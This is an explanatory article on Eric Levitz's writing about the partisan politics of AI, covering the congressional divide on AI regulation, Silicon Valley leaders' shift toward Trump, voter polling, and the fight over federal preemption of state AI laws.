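# Eric Levitz on the Partisan Politics of AI

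## Who Eric Levitz is and how the parties divide on AI

Eric Levitz is an American political journalist and a senior correspondent at Vox, a news site focused on explaining politics and policy. He writes mostly about elections, public opinion and economic policy. Since January 2025 he has also written about the politics of artificial intelligence: why technology executives moved toward Donald Trump, whether the Democratic Party should campaign against AI companies, and whether AI threatens office jobs. The parties were barely divided on AI in 2023. Now most Republicans in Congress want the government to leave AI largely alone and most Democrats there want more rules, but the two parties' voters are almost equally uneasy about the technology.

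### Career and writings on AI

Before joining Vox, Levitz was an associate editor at New York magazine and wrote for its politics site, Intelligencer. His best-known subjects there had little to do with technology. Longform's *Eric Levitz*, an archive page for his magazine work, lists an August 2020 interview with David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, about what moves American voters. Bunk's *Eric Levitz*, a similar page on a site about American history, lists two essays from late 2021, one on how free-market ideology survived the pandemic and one on right-wing intellectuals who excused the disenfranchisement of Black Americans after Reconstruction. By May 2024 he was at Vox. WNYC's *Eric Levitz* lists a public radio appearance that month in which he explained Joe Biden's weak polling among young, Black and Latino voters.

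He takes political sides in his writing. In January 2025 he called Trump "America's favorite insurrectionist" and described Elon Musk as a leading patron of far-right politics. But he often criticizes arguments popular on his own side. In July 2024, when many Democrats still defended Biden's candidacy, he wrote that history gave the party no reason to keep its nominee.

Three of his Vox essays matter most for the politics of AI:

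- January 2025, *How Democrats alienated Big Tech*: why the industry's leaders warmed to Trump, and whether Democrats would gain or lose by continuing to regulate them.
- 30 December 2025, Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025): a reply to Democrats who wanted the party to run on the AI backlash, meaning public opposition to AI and its companies over data centers, electricity bills, jobs and safety.
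- 5 March 2026, Vox's *4 reasons why AI (probably) won’t take your job* (2026): grounds for doubting predictions of mass white-collar unemployment.

The March essay is less of a break with the gloomy forecasts than its title suggests. In it, Levitz wrote that he takes the threat to jobs seriously and had outlined the case for alarm in earlier essays.

### How he argues

*How Democrats alienated Big Tech* is a typical example of Levitz's method. It begins with two explanations that Democrats were giving one another for the tech industry's turn to the right. Pro-business Democrats argued that the Biden administration needlessly drove away a powerful industry by adopting an anti-corporate program that was bad policy and hurt the party politically. Progressives argued that Biden's attempts to restrain the big technology companies were good policy and good politics, because voters dislike monopolies,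 and that an industry growing so rich was going to drift toward the more pro-business party whatever Democrats did. Much of the disagreement is about antitrust enforcement, which is government action to stop companies from gaining or abusing monopoly power.

Levitz objects that the debate conflates several questions. He sets aside whether Biden's antitrust policy was worthwhile on the merits, which he calls an ideological question. He focuses on two questions that he regards as factual: how and why the industry's politics changed in the Biden years, and whether maintaining or building on Biden's approach would hurt or help Democrats.

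Whether the antitrust cases were right is a separate question from whether they hurt the party politically, so a Democrat could take a position that neither camp holds. For example, a Democrat could think the cases were right but lost the party allies and money, or that they were misguided but did no electoral harm. Levitz concludes that the answers are more complicated than either progressive or pro-business Democrats allow.

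That verdict is safe because it would be true of most political disputes, so the particular reasons he gives matter more. Facts and values are also harder to separate than he suggests. Whether a tougher stance on technology companies would win votes is a factual question in principle, but nobody has yet run such campaigns, and people tend to fill gaps in the evidence with their ideology.

In the two later essays, Levitz instead opens with the opposing case, stated forcefully as though he believed it, and then signals his disagreement with a short sentence beginning "Or so". His December 2025 Vox essay begins by describing a despised industry that takes Americans' water and raises their power bills as part of a plot against their jobs. Readers get the rival view before the rebuttal, but in a mocking form. "Nefarious plot" and "accursed corporations" are Levitz's phrases, and the Democratic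 operatives he was answering made their case more soberly.

Near the end of his March 2026 Vox essay, Levitz concedes that everything he has just written could be true and AI could still badly damage the prospects of office workers. He disputes the forecasters' certainty. He doesn't offer a confident forecast of his own, which makes the essay harder to refute but also less useful to anyone who has to plan.

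### The divide in Congress

AI was not a partisan subject when Congress first took it up. Rep. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that around the time he arrived in 2023, departing Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi told him AI was the most important issue Congress was going to face. In 2024 the House leaders of both parties appointed a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats. All 24 members signed on to the 85 recommendations in its 253-page report. Magaziner blames Trump for much of what went wrong afterwards, saying the president's early decision to take a hands-off approach set Congress back.

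Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor at NOTUS, tried in 2026 to measure how far the parties had moved apart on AI. She collected public statements and proposed bills from as many members of Congress as she could and sorted the members into three groups: generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. She usually classified members as critical if they sponsored a bill for stronger safeguards or made a skeptical statement, such as Sen. Ron Wyden of Oregon's warning about AI and privacy. Members who called for deregulation to speed up AI development were usually classified as positive, including Sen. Mike Lee of Utah, who had argued for easier permits for AI infrastructure. Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews, 38 more sent statements, and she adjusted her categories in response.

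She found enough material to classify 256 of the 535 members, though her breakdown of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents adds up to 255. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive, and fewer than 15% were critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60% were generally critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

A gap that wide would remain even if a fair number of members were misclassified. But more than half of Congress is missing from the data, and members who have said nothing about AI may well hold milder views than those who have. Mathur calls her method inherently subjective. Her rules also measure attitudes to regulation more than attitudes to the technology, so a member who is enthusiastic about AI and wants safety rules for it could easily be classed as a critic. Bernie Sanders, who has sponsored a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers, has said that AI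 is not inherently bad and that what matters is who controls it.

The replies Mathur received show that the parties differ in how comfortable their members are with their position on AI, as well as in the position itself. Her first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. When she wrote to the members, anxious press aides told her that the label was too simple and that their boss had a nuanced view. Rep. Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that failure to prepare for AI could bring "a revolution on our hands". After her email he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" alongside its dangers, and she moved him to the mixed group. A dozen members is about 9% of the Democrats she classified, so her first count must have had roughly two-thirds of them as critics, close to the share of Republicans in the positive group. The only Republican request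 for a change came from an aide whose boss was very positive and did not want to be called mixed.

The Republicans who answered gave two main reasons for their views. They expect great benefits from AI and think regulation would slow them, and they want the United States to stay ahead of China. None of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation, and Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri is a well-known Republican critic of the industry.

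Much of the fight in Congress is over whether states or the federal government should write the rules for AI. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject, in this case state AI laws. A state-law moratorium is a blunter version that would bar states from enforcing their AI laws for a number of years. House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium, which the Senate rejected overwhelmingly in the summer of 2025. In 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a bill that would set some national safety guidelines and preempt state rules for AI developers. Mathur expected the bill to struggle for votes in both parties.

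### What Democrats have not settled

Republicans in Congress have a recognizable position on AI, while Democrats only lean toward one. In January, Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a party torn between a populist message, aimed at technology billionaires and data centers, and a friendlier one about innovation. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had just set up a commission on AI policy, and advocacy groups were already complaining that its leaders had deep ties to big technology companies.

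Seven months later, little had changed on policy. According to Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA*, published in August 2026, voters had no idea what most Democrats wanted to do about regulating AI models, using AI in schools or preparing for lost jobs. Individual Democrats, usually on the party's left, had made proposals, but these had not caught on with other members. At a dinner in May, someone asked Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, what his party would do differently if it won control of Congress, "even just something small", and he replied that it would hold hearings.

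Democrats' rhetoric on AI was changing faster than their policy agenda. Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that by the end of October, Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the next presidential race.

Money is one reason for the hesitation. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told NOTUS that AI interests were putting a tremendous amount into the 2026 elections and that this affects members of Congress. Some of this money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. In November 2025, a new AI super PAC chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running in a crowded Democratic primary for the US House. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*,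 judged that the attack had failed. Whether or not such a campaign hurts its target, other politicians can see that opposing the industry may bring them a well-funded opponent.

Principle is also a factor. Some Democrats share the Republican worry about China, and most of those Mathur interviewed said they wanted to protect consumers without holding back the companies.

### The voters

Outside Congress, Republicans and Democrats barely differ on AI. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites polling in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. It also cites another poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. NOTUS reports that most Republican voters and most Democratic voters oppose data centers in their own area.

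The poll found a one-point difference between the parties' supporters, but in the database their representatives differ by more than 40 points in the share who are critical. The two don't measure quite the same thing, because the poll asked about a mood and Mathur sorted politicians largely by what they want the law to do. A Republican voter could be uneasy about AI and also distrust federal regulators. Voters' views on regulation would be a better comparison, and Winsor (2026) writes in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* that overwhelming majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans want tougher rules for AI. The source is an opinion newsletter urging Democrats to take up the cause, but its claim is consistent with the other polling. On the available evidence, Republican politicians are a good deal further from their own voters on AI than Democratic politicians are from theirs.

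Republicans may escape punishment at the polls for their position on AI largely because of the issue's low salience. Salience is how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice, as distinct from which side the voter takes. Someone can dislike AI intensely and still vote on grocery prices or immigration, so a poll that finds AI unpopular doesn't show whether people will vote accordingly. Axios took it as given in August 2026 that AI was not a top issue for most voters, apart from the link between data centers and electricity costs. GZERO Media reported that Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expected AI to be "background music" in that year's politics. A politician can side with a president or a donor against the voters at little risk while salience is low, but the same position becomes dangerous if salience rises, as it may with electricity bills. Much of the disagreement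 between Levitz and the Democrats who want to run against AI concerns this difference between disliking AI and voting on it.

### Control of Congress from January 2027

Democrats won the House and the Senate in the November 2026 midterms and will take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Trump remains president, so the country will have divided government, which the political scientist Daniel Schlozman discusses in a Truthdig interview about the results, *Everybody Moves Leftward* (2026). Mathur's database describes the Congress that sat before the election. In the new one, Democrats, who lean toward regulation, will have more members and will choose which bills reach the floor. They can hold the hearings that Markey promised without Trump's approval, but an AI bill will still need his signature or a two-thirds vote in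 each chamber to override his veto, which would require many Republican votes.

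## Why Silicon Valley's leaders moved toward Trump

Levitz's *How Democrats alienated Big Tech* opens with two appearances by Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. In January 2017, Brin joined progressives at San Francisco's airport to protest Donald Trump's travel ban. In January 2025, he sat with Trump's camp at the inauguration, as did Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Tim Cook of Apple and Sundar Pichai of Google. Levitz also mentions Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who called Hillary Clinton the "obvious choice" in 2016 and endorsed Trump in 2024. Levitz writes that such men have "(apparently)" warmed to Trump. That hedge is sensible, because attendance is poor evidence of belief when the new administration could help or hurt all six guests' companies.

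The founders, investors and executives who support Trump or the Republican Party are often called the tech right. The label doesn't cover their employees, most of whom are Democrats.

### The argument among Democrats

Some Democrats think their party drove the industry away. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a major Democratic donor, said on a podcast in July 2025 that Democrats "really did alienate a section of Silicon Valley" with attacks on cryptocurrency and on the big technology companies (Fortune, 2025). A commentary in CalMatters, a California news site, describes a "techlash trap", in which Democratic elites blamed technology companies for political failures and gave up the optimism that had made theirs the party of the future (CalMatters, 2026). It calls the political result a disaster that lost Democrats the support of founders, investors, engineers and many younger voters.

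Progressives reply that the industry was never the Democrats' ally. In *Flawed framework*, Teachout (2024) told Democrats to accept that big technology companies are part of the political opposition and are working on Trump's behalf. Nidhi Hegde, in *Anti-Monopoly Is the Path Forward*, cites Zuckerberg, who loosened Meta's content moderation in January 2025. The company then said it would end its diversity programs. Zuckerberg never admitted that he was courting the Trump administration, but Hegde thinks it safe to assume he was, since Meta faced antitrust actions that threatened its business. Levitz summarizes the progressive view as a belief that Biden antagonized the industry too little.

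Hoffman and Hegde are partly talking about different people. Meta was defending itself in cases brought by the government and had an obvious reason to flatter whoever ran the government. A venture capitalist with stakes in fifty startups was not a defendant in those cases, and his complaints were about taxes, crypto rules and the market for selling companies.

### The "deal" and the survey of founders

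Levitz writes that many people in the industry describe an implicit "deal" that had held Silicon Valley and the Democrats together before the break. Democrats would support new technology, celebrate entrepreneurs and regulate the digital world lightly. In return, technology moguls would donate to Democratic candidates and philanthropies, and back socially liberal causes, progressive taxation and gradual expansions of the welfare state.

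Levitz points out that this was a good bargain for the typical founder, because the party embraced nearly everything he wanted anyway. That weakens the idea of a bargain. If founders already favored higher taxes and a bigger welfare state, they gave up little by supporting them, and the two sides may mostly have agreed.

His evidence is a 2017 study of technology entrepreneurs by the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein. They started from a list of founders that the business database Crunchbase had compiled from securities filings on early venture capital investments. Ferenstein wrote for Brookings that more than 600 founders answered the survey. They also surveyed the general public and partisan donors for comparison.

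Despite the stereotype of the libertarian entrepreneur, more than 75% of the founders explicitly rejected libertarian ideology, according to Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, an account of the survey by one of the researchers. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that wealthy founders were more liberal than all but the most ardent progressives on trade, taxation and social issues, but more conservative than most Republicans on regulation. Levitz adds that they were well to the right on labor unions. The researchers called this combination "liberal-tarian".

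*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018), the later paper on the survey, concludes more broadly that rich people from different industries want different things, partly because industries attract people with different predispositions. So whether the growing influence of the rich increases inequality depends on which industry they come from and which policies are at stake.

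The survey is good evidence of where the alliance was weak. Founders and Democrats agreed on most things but disagreed on regulation and unions, so a Democratic administration that cared more about both was likely to strain the alliance. The survey is weaker evidence about the men at the inauguration, because Cook and Pichai are hired executives and the founders who were there run companies far larger than the typical one in the sample. It also came before Biden took office, so it can't show whether anyone changed his mind.

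It also doesn't settle the Democrats' quarrel. Hoffman's side can say that founders were willing to pay higher taxes and asked mainly not to be regulated, which was a small concession to make for their support. Progressives can say that the regulation founders refused was the one thing the public needed. Which side is right depends on how much good the regulation did, which is the ideological question Levitz sets aside.

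### What the investors complained about

According to Levitz, the alliance between Silicon Valley and the Democrats had always been tense because Democrats were the party of regulation and organized labor, and in recent years both sides soured on it. The investors who left instead describe the break as something done to them.

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump on their podcast in July 2024. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) lists taxes, AI policy and policy on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, as their main examples of how Biden would stifle innovation. Andreessen's "final straw" was a Treasury proposal for a 25% tax on unrealized capital gains, which are increases in the value of unsold assets.

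A tax was an odd final grievance for an industry whose founders supposedly liked taxes. Semafor offered an explanation that month. Technology investors hold most of their wealth in shares of private companies that they can't easily sell, and it was hard to see how venture capital could operate if they owed tax on unrealized gains every year. If that is right, they objected less to higher taxes than to a rule that would upend their business, which is closer to the founders' dislike of regulation. Semafor also noted that Biden's record on technology looked fairly good on paper, because his industrial policy laws had put a great deal of money into the sector.

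Andreessen later gave a more cultural explanation. In *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms*, an interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he said that "the kids turned on capitalism in a very fundamental way" and became some version of radical Marxists, which he connected with the rise of Bernie Sanders. One blogger who shared the interview replied that Sanders just wants universal healthcare and well-enforced antitrust rules.

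The economist Paul Krugman gave a better reply in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*. He pointed out that trust in technology companies fell in every group, and that if radical universities were the cause, it should have fallen mainly among their recent students. Krugman blames the companies. He says many people feel that tech products are getting worse as the companies exploit their market position instead of making new and useful things.

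Andreessen and Levitz agree that the Democratic side changed. Andreessen says the founders stayed the same while everyone around them became irrational, but Levitz says the founders changed too.

Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, is closer to Levitz because he doesn't rely on one cause. Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right* gives seven factors, including taxes, antitrust, crypto and the "techlash", the turn of opinion against technology companies. His discussion of antitrust helps explain why executives took it so personally. Economists had worried about what monopolies do to prices, wages and growth. The progressive scholars who led the new movement tended to worry more that big companies were gaining too much control over politics, and wanted to make them smaller. Biden put the best known of these scholars, Lina Khan, in charge of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two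 main antitrust agencies. The charge that a company is too powerful is harder for its executives to answer than a claim about prices, which they can dispute with data.

Some of the investors' troubles had little to do with Democrats. Ben Tarnoff wrote in The New York Review of Books in September 2024 that venture capital funds raised a record $173 billion in 2022 and 60% less in 2023. He blamed rising interest rates and a shortage of "exits", the stock market listings and acquisitions through which investors get their money back. Large companies were cutting costs and buying fewer startups, and antitrust enforcement by Biden officials such as Khan discouraged deals further.

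### Power over workers

Nathan Schneider, a professor of media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, thinks the move is not puzzling, as he explains in *Tech's Turn to Trump was a Labor Story*. In *Big Tech's turn to Trump is not mysterious*, he writes that the industry's leaders changed sides for a reason business elites have always had: "they want more power over their workers." He points to Musk's firings and to layoffs across the industry.

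Schneider and Andreessen describe much the same conflict but disagree about who was right. Andreessen saw young people who had turned against capitalism, while Schneider sees bosses who wanted to discipline their staff.

The relationship between bosses and staff did change. Early in Trump's first term, Google employees walked out to protest his immigration restrictions, and the company's chief executive and a co-founder joined them. Jeremy Lyons, who took part in that walkout, marched against Trump again in San Jose in April 2025. This time no executives were in sight, and the technology worker leading the march with a bullhorn would not give his full name (Riccardi, 2025, *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, Associated Press).

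Levitz would accept part of Schneider's argument, since he lists unions among the subjects on which founders were conservative and Democrats were not. But Schneider thinks technology's leaders behave like any other owners, while Levitz builds on Broockman and colleagues' finding that founders were unlike the other groups they surveyed.

Schneider's account also doesn't fully explain the timing. Founders already disliked unions in 2017, when most of them supported Democrats, so this dislike alone can't explain why some of them later stopped supporting the party. Something else must have changed, perhaps the workers' willingness to protest or, after the layoffs, their bargaining power.

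Unpopular Front's *Big Tech's Class War Politics* also treats the turn as class conflict, but considers why it happened when it did. It cites Henry Farrell, a political scientist who rejects what he calls the "spurned lover" theory, that progressives drove their old friends in technology to the right by being mean to them. Farrell suspects that a crisis made a political and intellectual shift possible. This would explain why old interests led to new loyalties, but not, by itself, why the shift was toward Trump.

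### When the break began

Levitz places the change in the Biden years, but Jordan McGillis places it earlier. In a January 2026 article in The Argument, McGillis disputes the usual liberal explanation, which he attributes to Smith among others, that the industry's leaders swung right because Biden had swung too far left. He traces the change to a "techno-populism" that was never mainly about free markets, and his evidence includes a 2020 email by the investor Peter Thiel.

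Several facts support him. Hegde notes that some of the antitrust actions against Meta began in Trump's first term, so the government's hostility was not purely a Biden policy. Andreessen dates his disillusionment to the rise of Sanders, who first ran for president in 2015. When a newspaper presented Andreessen and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya as new defectors from Biden in mid-2024, The Information objected that both had made their leanings clear long before.

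But the same article in The Information shows how little money had followed. Pirate Wires, a news site run by Mike Solana of Thiel's firm Founders Fund, had found that venture capitalists' donations for the 2024 election favored Democrats over Republicans by more than four to one. The site had no obvious reason to exaggerate support for Democrats. According to The Information, Biden's disastrous debate with Trump that June changed everything.

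McGillis may well be right about the ideas of a few influential men, but a break before 2021 doesn't fit the donations of the industry's wealthy as a group. Biden's policies don't explain the donations very neatly either, because he had been in office for more than three years by the time of Solana's count. The late shift suggests that some donors were waiting to see who would win.

Republicans also courted Silicon Valley's leaders, though accounts centered on Democrats' mistakes give this less attention. A Washington Post analysis of political giving by the 100 richest Americans, summarized by FlowingData (2025), found that the wealthiest people in tech had rebelled against Biden's criticism and policing of their industry, and that Republicans had wooed them by embracing cryptocurrency and promising to limit AI regulation. Trump's running mate, JD Vance, had been a venture capitalist in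 San Francisco.

### How far Silicon Valley moved

"Silicon Valley" can mean a few billionaires, a class of investors, several hundred thousand employees or a place, and the evidence differs for each.

Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, voted 68% to 28% for Kamala Harris in 2024. The county had swung 8 points toward Trump since 2020, but according to Riccardi so had California as a whole. Tarnoff gives Biden's 2020 share in the county as 72%, so the Democratic share fell by about four points. Many voters in the county don't work in technology, and the totals could hide a larger shift among those who do. But Dave Johnson, executive director of the local Republican Party, said of the Democrats' hold on the valley, "I would not say there are cracks in the ice." He said his party had gained some members, but few from the industry.

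Employees were overwhelmingly Democratic to begin with. The In These Times article *If We Don’t Break Up Big Tech, We’ll All Be Uber Drivers* puts the share of big technology companies' employees who gave to Democrats at 95%, and Silicon Valley's contributions to Clinton in 2016 at 60 times those to Trump. Riccardi found that many ordinary workers were still liberal in 2025, and increasingly nervous and disillusioned. Lenny Siegel, a former mayor of Mountain View, told him that the shift was "a handful of people who've gotten the attention."

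The industry's donations did shift toward Republicans, and much of the money was Musk's. According to The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, Democrats received 98% of the industry's donations in 2020, but by late 2025 nearly three-quarters was going to Republicans, and nearly half of all the spending came from Musk. If all of his money went to Republicans, the rest of the industry's was split about evenly between the parties. Even without him, the change since 2020 would be enormous if the two figures count the same kinds of donor, but they may not. According to Truthdig's *2025*, a review of the industry's year under Trump, most technology capitalists spent more on Harris than on Trump in 2024, and Musk's $260 million tipped the balance.

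These figures are compatible if much of the money from donors other than Musk went to Trump only after he had won. Companies usually try to get on with whoever is in power, and Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund only months after Trump had threatened to imprison him. In September 2024, Tarnoff described Trumpism as a minority tendency among the industry's elites, and the county's vote and the donations before the election are consistent with that description.

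How Silicon Valley's leaders act now that Trump's party has lost Congress will help show which of them backed him out of conviction. Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that within a week of the midterms, some technology leaders were planning a dramatic change of strategy after two years of extraordinary access to the president.

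### What the break cost Democrats

The full title of Levitz's essay ends with "and why it might not matter", a claim about elections that has to be judged separately for votes and for money.

Democrats lost few votes that can be traced to the technology industry. CalMatters' commentator names engineers among the people Democrats alienated, but Silicon Valley shifted no more than the rest of California. The same commentator argues that ordinary voters never wanted anti-technology populism, since they like the products and use them every day. But people can like a product and still want rules for the company that makes it, and about half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2024 that they wanted more regulation of technology companies. Pew also found that 71% of Republicans thought these companies favored liberal views, up from 64% in 2018, so the tech right had not yet done much to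 improve the industry's reputation among Republicans.

Harris's clear defeat is awkward for progressives too. Matt Stoller, a leading writer against monopolies, calls antimonopoly policy immensely popular and the Biden administration the most aggressive on antitrust in our lifetimes, but he doesn't think there is a simple explanation for why she lost anyway. Voters may well have approved of the lawsuits but voted based on other issues, in which case antitrust neither lost Democrats the election nor helped them much.

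The loss of money is easier to see. Musk's $260 million was a large sum even for a presidential race, but giving it was one man's decision, and a friendlier antitrust policy might not have changed it. Donations before the 2024 election suggest that most of the party's other rich supporters in technology had not left.

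## Trump's AI policy and the fight over state AI laws

If technology leaders backed Trump partly to escape regulation, his second term should show what they got in return. Levitz has judged one part of that bargain in his Vox essay of 28 May 2026, *MAGA’s civil war over immigration is over. Silicon Valley lost*, but the essay is about visas rather than AI. Searches found no article by him on federal preemption of state AI laws or on the administration's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, so his position on both is unclear.

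The week before that essay, the immigration service announced that visa holders who want permanent residence (a green card) must apply from their home countries except in "extraordinary circumstances". For more than 50 years, they had been able to stay in the United States while they applied. Some wait over a decade for an answer, so the rule could force out hundreds of thousands of legal immigrants. The tech right had wanted to keep out low-skilled illegal immigrants but admit the talented people its companies hire. Levitz saw the rule as a triumph for the nativists in Trump's coalition.

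Levitz's title is more definite than his evidence supports. As he notes, officials also said that applicants who bring an "economic benefit" could stay, which describes nearly anyone with a job. If officials apply the exception generously, technology companies will lose few employees even though they lost the argument.

Immigration is also a hard test for the alliance. Founders had mostly leaned left except on regulation and unions, so a Republican president was always likely to disappoint them on other issues. Regulation is the fairer test because the founders and Trump's party wanted much the same thing on it.

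### The moratorium and the defense bill

Biden had ordered AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Trump revoked this order on his first day back in office and signed one on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership" in AI three days later. But states were writing their own rules, and 38 of them had passed about 100 AI measures by the end of July 2025, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025).

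Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium, which they put in that summer's budget bill. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a budget bill can pass with a simple majority if its provisions concern federal money. Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the moratorium to broadband grants. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, blames its failure on this workaround and on vague wording that reached further than Cruz's team admitted.

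The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the provision was certain to fail.

The administration's next proposal, its AI Action Plan, endorsed a more limited version of preemption (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Trump urged them to put it in the annual defense bill or pass it separately.

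But the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so it needed Democrats. The Institute for Law & AI thought the attempt unlikely to succeed, and it failed in December. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*, written from the states' side, places the defeat in a longer history in which technology companies have complained about a "patchwork" of state laws since Californians adopted a privacy law by ballot in 2020.

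### What the executive order can and cannot do

After failing twice in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, creating an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. The Next Web (2026) reports that the task force began work on 10 January. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* explains that the task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws, and that the order also takes steps to withhold federal money, including broadband grants, from states with "onerous" ones. The Commerce Department has to identify those laws, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI order*.

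An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can't repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. Preempting state law requires a federal law, which Congress must pass. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has used this argument to contest every federal preemption move since the order. EPIC is right about a president acting alone. A federal agency can sometimes override state law, but only with power from Congress, and Congress has passed no general law on AI.

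That leaves lawsuits and money. The task force can ask a judge to strike down a state law because it conflicts with federal law, which is difficult when there is so little federal AI law. It can also argue that the state law puts an unconstitutional burden on commerce between states, but this is hard to win too. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected that argument against a California law that bars the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states.

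The president's threat to withhold broadband money could work even if his administration never wins a case against a state law, because a governor may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk to rural internet service. But Congress approved those grants for broadband, so a state that lost them could sue, arguing that the president had added a condition Congress never set.

Despite the threat, states were increasingly regulating AI in June 2026, six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Some legislators may still have dropped or weakened bills to avoid a fight, and a count of the laws that passed would not show this.

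### One standard or fifty

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer usually offers the same model across the country and can't easily train a different one for each state. If California sets the strictest rule, a company may have to follow it everywhere, and Texans then live under a law that none of their elected representatives voted for. Large companies can afford lawyers to track fifty sets of rules, but a startup may not be able to. Trump adds that one standard would keep the country ahead of China.

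Some critics of his order accept much of this. Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, agrees that the patchwork is becoming hard for national developers to navigate. But in *Three Issues with the Trump Administration's Proposed Preemption of State AI Laws*, Nabil (2025) objects that the administration went well beyond this problem. He says it tried to keep states from making AI rules even in fields they have long governed, without first working out where the country needs a national standard.

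The opponents' best argument is that the state laws would have had no federal replacement. When Congress preempts state laws, it usually replaces them with a national rule. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended the states' rules for ten years and left later Congresses to write national ones, which they might never have done. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, opponents also argue that policy experiments are worth more than uniformity while the technology is changing fast, and that states are used to regulating many of the fields where people use AI, such as education and policing.

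The argument for a single national standard is strongest for rules about how companies train and test models, because a model is the same product in every state and fifty versions of a rule would be wasteful. The argument for state laws is stronger when the rule is about how a landlord or a police department may use AI, which is the kind of local matter states have long handled. The moratorium covered both kinds of rules, which made it easier to oppose.

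### Republicans against their own president

Republican state officials had both principled and self-interested reasons to resist. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June. Attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws, so the moratorium would have taken away some of their powers. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, later argued that Trump's plan went against the Republican belief in letting states govern themselves. WNYC's *Trump's Effort to Ban State AI Laws* contrasts him with the Democratic governor of Colorado, who agreed with Trump that the framework has to be national.

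One Republican proposed a state bill that covered only companies using at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, a threshold only the very largest systems meet, and capped the penalty at $1 million. The White House still fought the bill. He told The Next Web that defending states' rights was especially important when a fellow Republican was in power, because it showed that the principle wasn't partisan.

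Trump's threat to withhold rural broadband money made the quarrel worse, because that money matters a great deal in Republican states. The blog nomadsvagabonds pointed out in *Friendly Fire* that he was making the threat to help San Francisco companies whose employees vote about 90% Democratic. Such a threat is also less effective against his own supporters than it would be against opponents.

The populists objected to the companies themselves. Most Republicans already believed technology companies favored liberals, and Trump was now asking them to protect those companies from their own state governments. Platformer's *How Trump is converting Republicans to AI safety* observes that his renewed push had people on the right talking like effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has long warned of AI catastrophe. By August 2026, activists with ties to the Tea Party, the conservative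 protest movement of the Obama years, were demonstrating against data centers, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

The tech right had won over Trump, and his administration took the industry's side on preempting state AI laws, but Republicans outside the administration resisted. Levitz's immigration essay describes a different conflict, in which the tech right lost to nativists inside the administration.

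### From the White House framework to the new Congress

On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a four-page legislative framework, an attempt to answer the complaint that the administration had nothing to replace state AI laws with. The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "fifty discordant ones". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls the framework thin on details.

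On 4 June, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a fuller proposal in a 269-page draft (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years instead of ten (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

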